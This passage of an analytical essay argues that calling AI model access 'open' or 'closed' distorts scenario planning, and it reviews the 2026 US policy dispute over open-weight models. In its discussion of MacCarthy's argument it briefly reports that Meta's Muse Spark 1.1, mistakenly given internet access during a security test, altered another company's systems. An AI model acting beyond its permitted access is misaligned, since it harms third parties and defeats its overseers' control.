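The term "closed" also doesn't specify who chooses the users. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which organisations got early access to their strongest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) cited two people who told CNBC that the government had begun to make that decision, although a White House official said that the government did not approve companies' releases. A foreign electricity company might be more likely to get access from a supplier that wants its business than from a government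 that puts domestic companies first.

The label "open" does not show how far behind the downloadable models are. Under Open parity, a hospital could replace its supplier's model with a downloadable one that is about as good, while under Fast followers the replacement might be most of a year behind.

The labels "open" and "closed" also leave out the licence and the hardware a model needs. A cautious company would obey a licence, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. Hardware needs also vary widely. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and Özcan and colleagues object to assessing them all under one "open-weight" label.

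The seven states also leave out licences and hardware, so a planner who cares about them has to add them whether using seven states or two. But the omission is easier to miss with two, because many people will take "open" to mean that anyone can use the model for anything, while a name like "Fast followers" doesn't suggest who can use the model or for what.

Some arrangements are neither open nor closed. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers give the weights of certain very capable models only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving its weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that access to some weights might also depend on an approved use. Many outsiders would then hold weights that the public couldn't download. Among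 the seven states, this would count as vetted access, which is a closer description than "open" or "closed" but still doesn't show that a recipient could leak the weights.

### Eighteen combinations instead of 63

Reducing access to open and closed also changes which worlds appear possible. Seven access states, three paces of progress and three government policies gave 63 combinations. Five were excluded because Open parity contradicts a ban on publishing frontier weights and seems implausible when progress takes off.

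With two access values there are only 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, nine for each value. Each of the nine open combinations stands for four detailed ones, and the grid shows how many of those four are consistent:

| Pace of progress | No policy | Review before release | Ban on frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Continues | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Takes off | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An analyst who uses only "open" and "closed" has to decide whether "open" is compatible with a ban, and whether it is compatible with a take-off. Neither question has a good yes-or-no answer, because both depend on which of the four open states the analyst means.

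If the analyst carries over both exclusions, this removes five of the 18 combinations, those in the bottom row and right-hand column of the grid. Each stands for four detailed combinations, making 20 in all, of which only the five with Open parity are inconsistent. The analyst would therefore mistakenly exclude the other 15, about a quarter of the 58 possible worlds.

One of those 15 combines Fast followers with a take-off and no policy. The best models improve very quickly, anyone who pays can use them, and downloadable models follow some months later. A power company would want to test its defences against that world, because attackers would keep getting much stronger models that nobody could withdraw.

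If the analyst instead drops both exclusions, all 18 combinations remain. This restores the 15 worlds, but also the five inconsistent ones. Some workshop participants given a scenario called "open, with a ban on frontier weights" may picture a world in which everyone can download the best model, which the ban makes impossible. Others may picture one in which weaker models follow eight months later. They could then disagree about a policy without noticing that they are discussing different worlds.

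The second error is easier to repair. The analyst can keep all 18 combinations and note that "open" excludes parity wherever there is a ban or a take-off, although this in effect brings back a third value.

### What happens when researchers split a scale in two

Psychologists often lose information in the same way, by measuring something such as anxiety on a long scale and then dividing people into "high" and "low" at the middle. Jacob Cohen calculated the loss in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). If the scores follow a bell curve and are split at the average, the correlation with another variable shrinks to about 80% of its original size. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40, so the share of variation that it explains falls from 25% to 16%. Uneven splits shrink the correlation further. Cohen compared the loss of statistical power to discarding between one-third and two-thirds of the sample.

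*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum et al., 2002) adds that splitting a quantitative variable in two treats people just on either side of the line as different and people far apart on the same side as identical. A split can also hide a nonlinear relationship, and splitting two related variables can produce effects that don't exist. The paper finds the practice rarely justified. The main exception is when people really fall into two distinct groups.

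Cohen's percentages don't apply to scenarios, because they describe correlations in a sample and a scenario set has no sample. The seven states also can't be put in a single order, because several pairs can't be ranked against each other.

The problem with the boundary does carry over, because the open-weight lag is a matter of degree. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. With a lag of two months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open-weight model can. With a lag of 11 months the factor is about 8, and with 13 months about 12. Under the binary, the first two cases count as open and the third as closed, although the second and third are much more alike. The seven states divide the same scale at one month and at 12 months, so they reduce this problem but don't remove it.

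The open/closed binary owes much of its appeal to the fact that individual models fall into two nearly distinct groups, those whose weights the public can download and those whose weights it can't. But a world contains thousands of models of both kinds, so calling it open or closed means choosing a cut-off.

### The American dispute over open weights in 2026

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the binary distorts policy as well as analysis. The paper divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, weights and the people who build it, each with its own degree of openness. It argues that treating openness as all or nothing makes an outright ban on open AI a realistic option. Governments considered restricting particular kinds of open-source software, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source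 software as a whole.

Four months after their article appeared, American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On July 16 Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, which would put it months behind the leading models. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered in 2025 whether to add several Chinese laboratories to a trade blacklist. American companies would have needed a licence to use the models of any laboratory on the list.

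Nvidia's letter of July 24 urged the government not to restrict open weights. It argued that they let hospitals, farms and small businesses use AI without paying for the most advanced models, protect customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. It added that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 by July 27, and dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* later put the number above 230.

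Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI company that had declined. OpenAI is hard to place in either camp because earlier that week it had warned policymakers about distillation while insisting that China's progress was no argument against openness.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and saw no safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He instead supported keeping powerful chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that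 broad access helps defenders. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

Critics thought these measures could amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, regarded distillation as a form of learning and rejected the comparison with theft. He warned that restrictions would leave the world's software dependent on non-American models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from safety rules that keep out competitors.

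Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones, while Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but don't show which are wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when an open-weight model fails a safety test. If the developer may not publish a model that fails, compulsory testing bans only some open-weight models. If passing requires that the developer be able to monitor users or repair the model later, no open-weight model can pass. Nobel and colleagues make this criticism of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. So a policy that treats open and closed models equally on paper can be mild or close to a total ban on open-weight models, depending on the test.

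The administration seems to have taken a different course. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that a new voluntary review of advanced models would not cover open-weight ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption applies to models made by US companies. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), companies would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and officials might review an exempt model later if its capabilities improved sharply. All of this comes from unnamed sources, because the White House has not published the framework. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

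Some people who favour open models were dissatisfied with the exemption. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the rules published.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes both banning open weights and exempting open-weight models from the review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave version 1.1, which is closed, access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision should not exempt the new version from testing.

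He also thinks governments could enforce a ban on models that fail. Most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or use them on large cloud services, and US law can reach both. He accepts that attackers abroad could still keep copies, so he wants China to cooperate.

The exemption would have different effects in states that share the label "open", so a scenario that specifies only "open" can't show how much it matters. Under Open parity, it would leave some of the most capable models in the world unreviewed. Under Fast followers, officials would already have examined a closed model with similar abilities some months earlier. That would give them a warning, but they would not have tested the open-weight model itself, whose safeguards users can remove.

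*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the United States had neither blacklisted the Chinese developers nor banned their models, and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies could buy. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage it without forbidding it. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The labels "open" and "closed" don't describe the effect of these policies, which leave the weights online but change who is willing to use them.

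### A compromise with three values

A third value would fix the counting problem if it separated Open parity from the other open states. Of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, the two exclusions would remove exactly the five inconsistent ones. The remaining 22 would represent all 58 consistent worlds and no inconsistent ones.

One way planners could divide the other six states is by lag, into "over a year", "under a year" and "at once". This suits the university because it matches the research column exactly. But it puts "Locked labs" and "Rental only" in the same group, and it gives general AI and hacking the same value in late 2026.

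The other way is by who can use the best models:

- **Withheld:** only the developer or vetted users can use them (Locked labs, Brief secret, Closed circle and Head start).
- **For sale:** anyone who pays can use them, but equally good weights take longer than a month to follow (Rental only and Fast followers).
- **Downloadable:** anyone can download an equally good model within a month (Open parity).

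This version separates general AI, which is for sale, from hacking capability, which is withheld. It suits the health ministry, whose first concern is whether it can get the service. But it doesn't distinguish Closed circle from Head start, which is a serious gap because the two give a power company very different amounts of time before attackers catch up.

Writers can fill most of that gap by stating the lag in months in the text of each scenario, as the British Government Office for Science does for Transformation Economy. A number in the text adds no combinations, and participants can compare it with the time their own plans need. The consistency check doesn't cover this number, so someone has to check that it fits the rest of the scenario. In the example with 63 combinations, leaving the lag out of the consistency check would cause no errors, because both exclusions concern parity, which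 "Downloadable" already covers.

Three states (withheld, for sale and downloadable), with a stated lag, are probably the best compromise for a general workshop. An organisation whose plans depend on vetting should split "withheld" further, because a company that can apply for access needs a different plan from one that can't get it on any terms.
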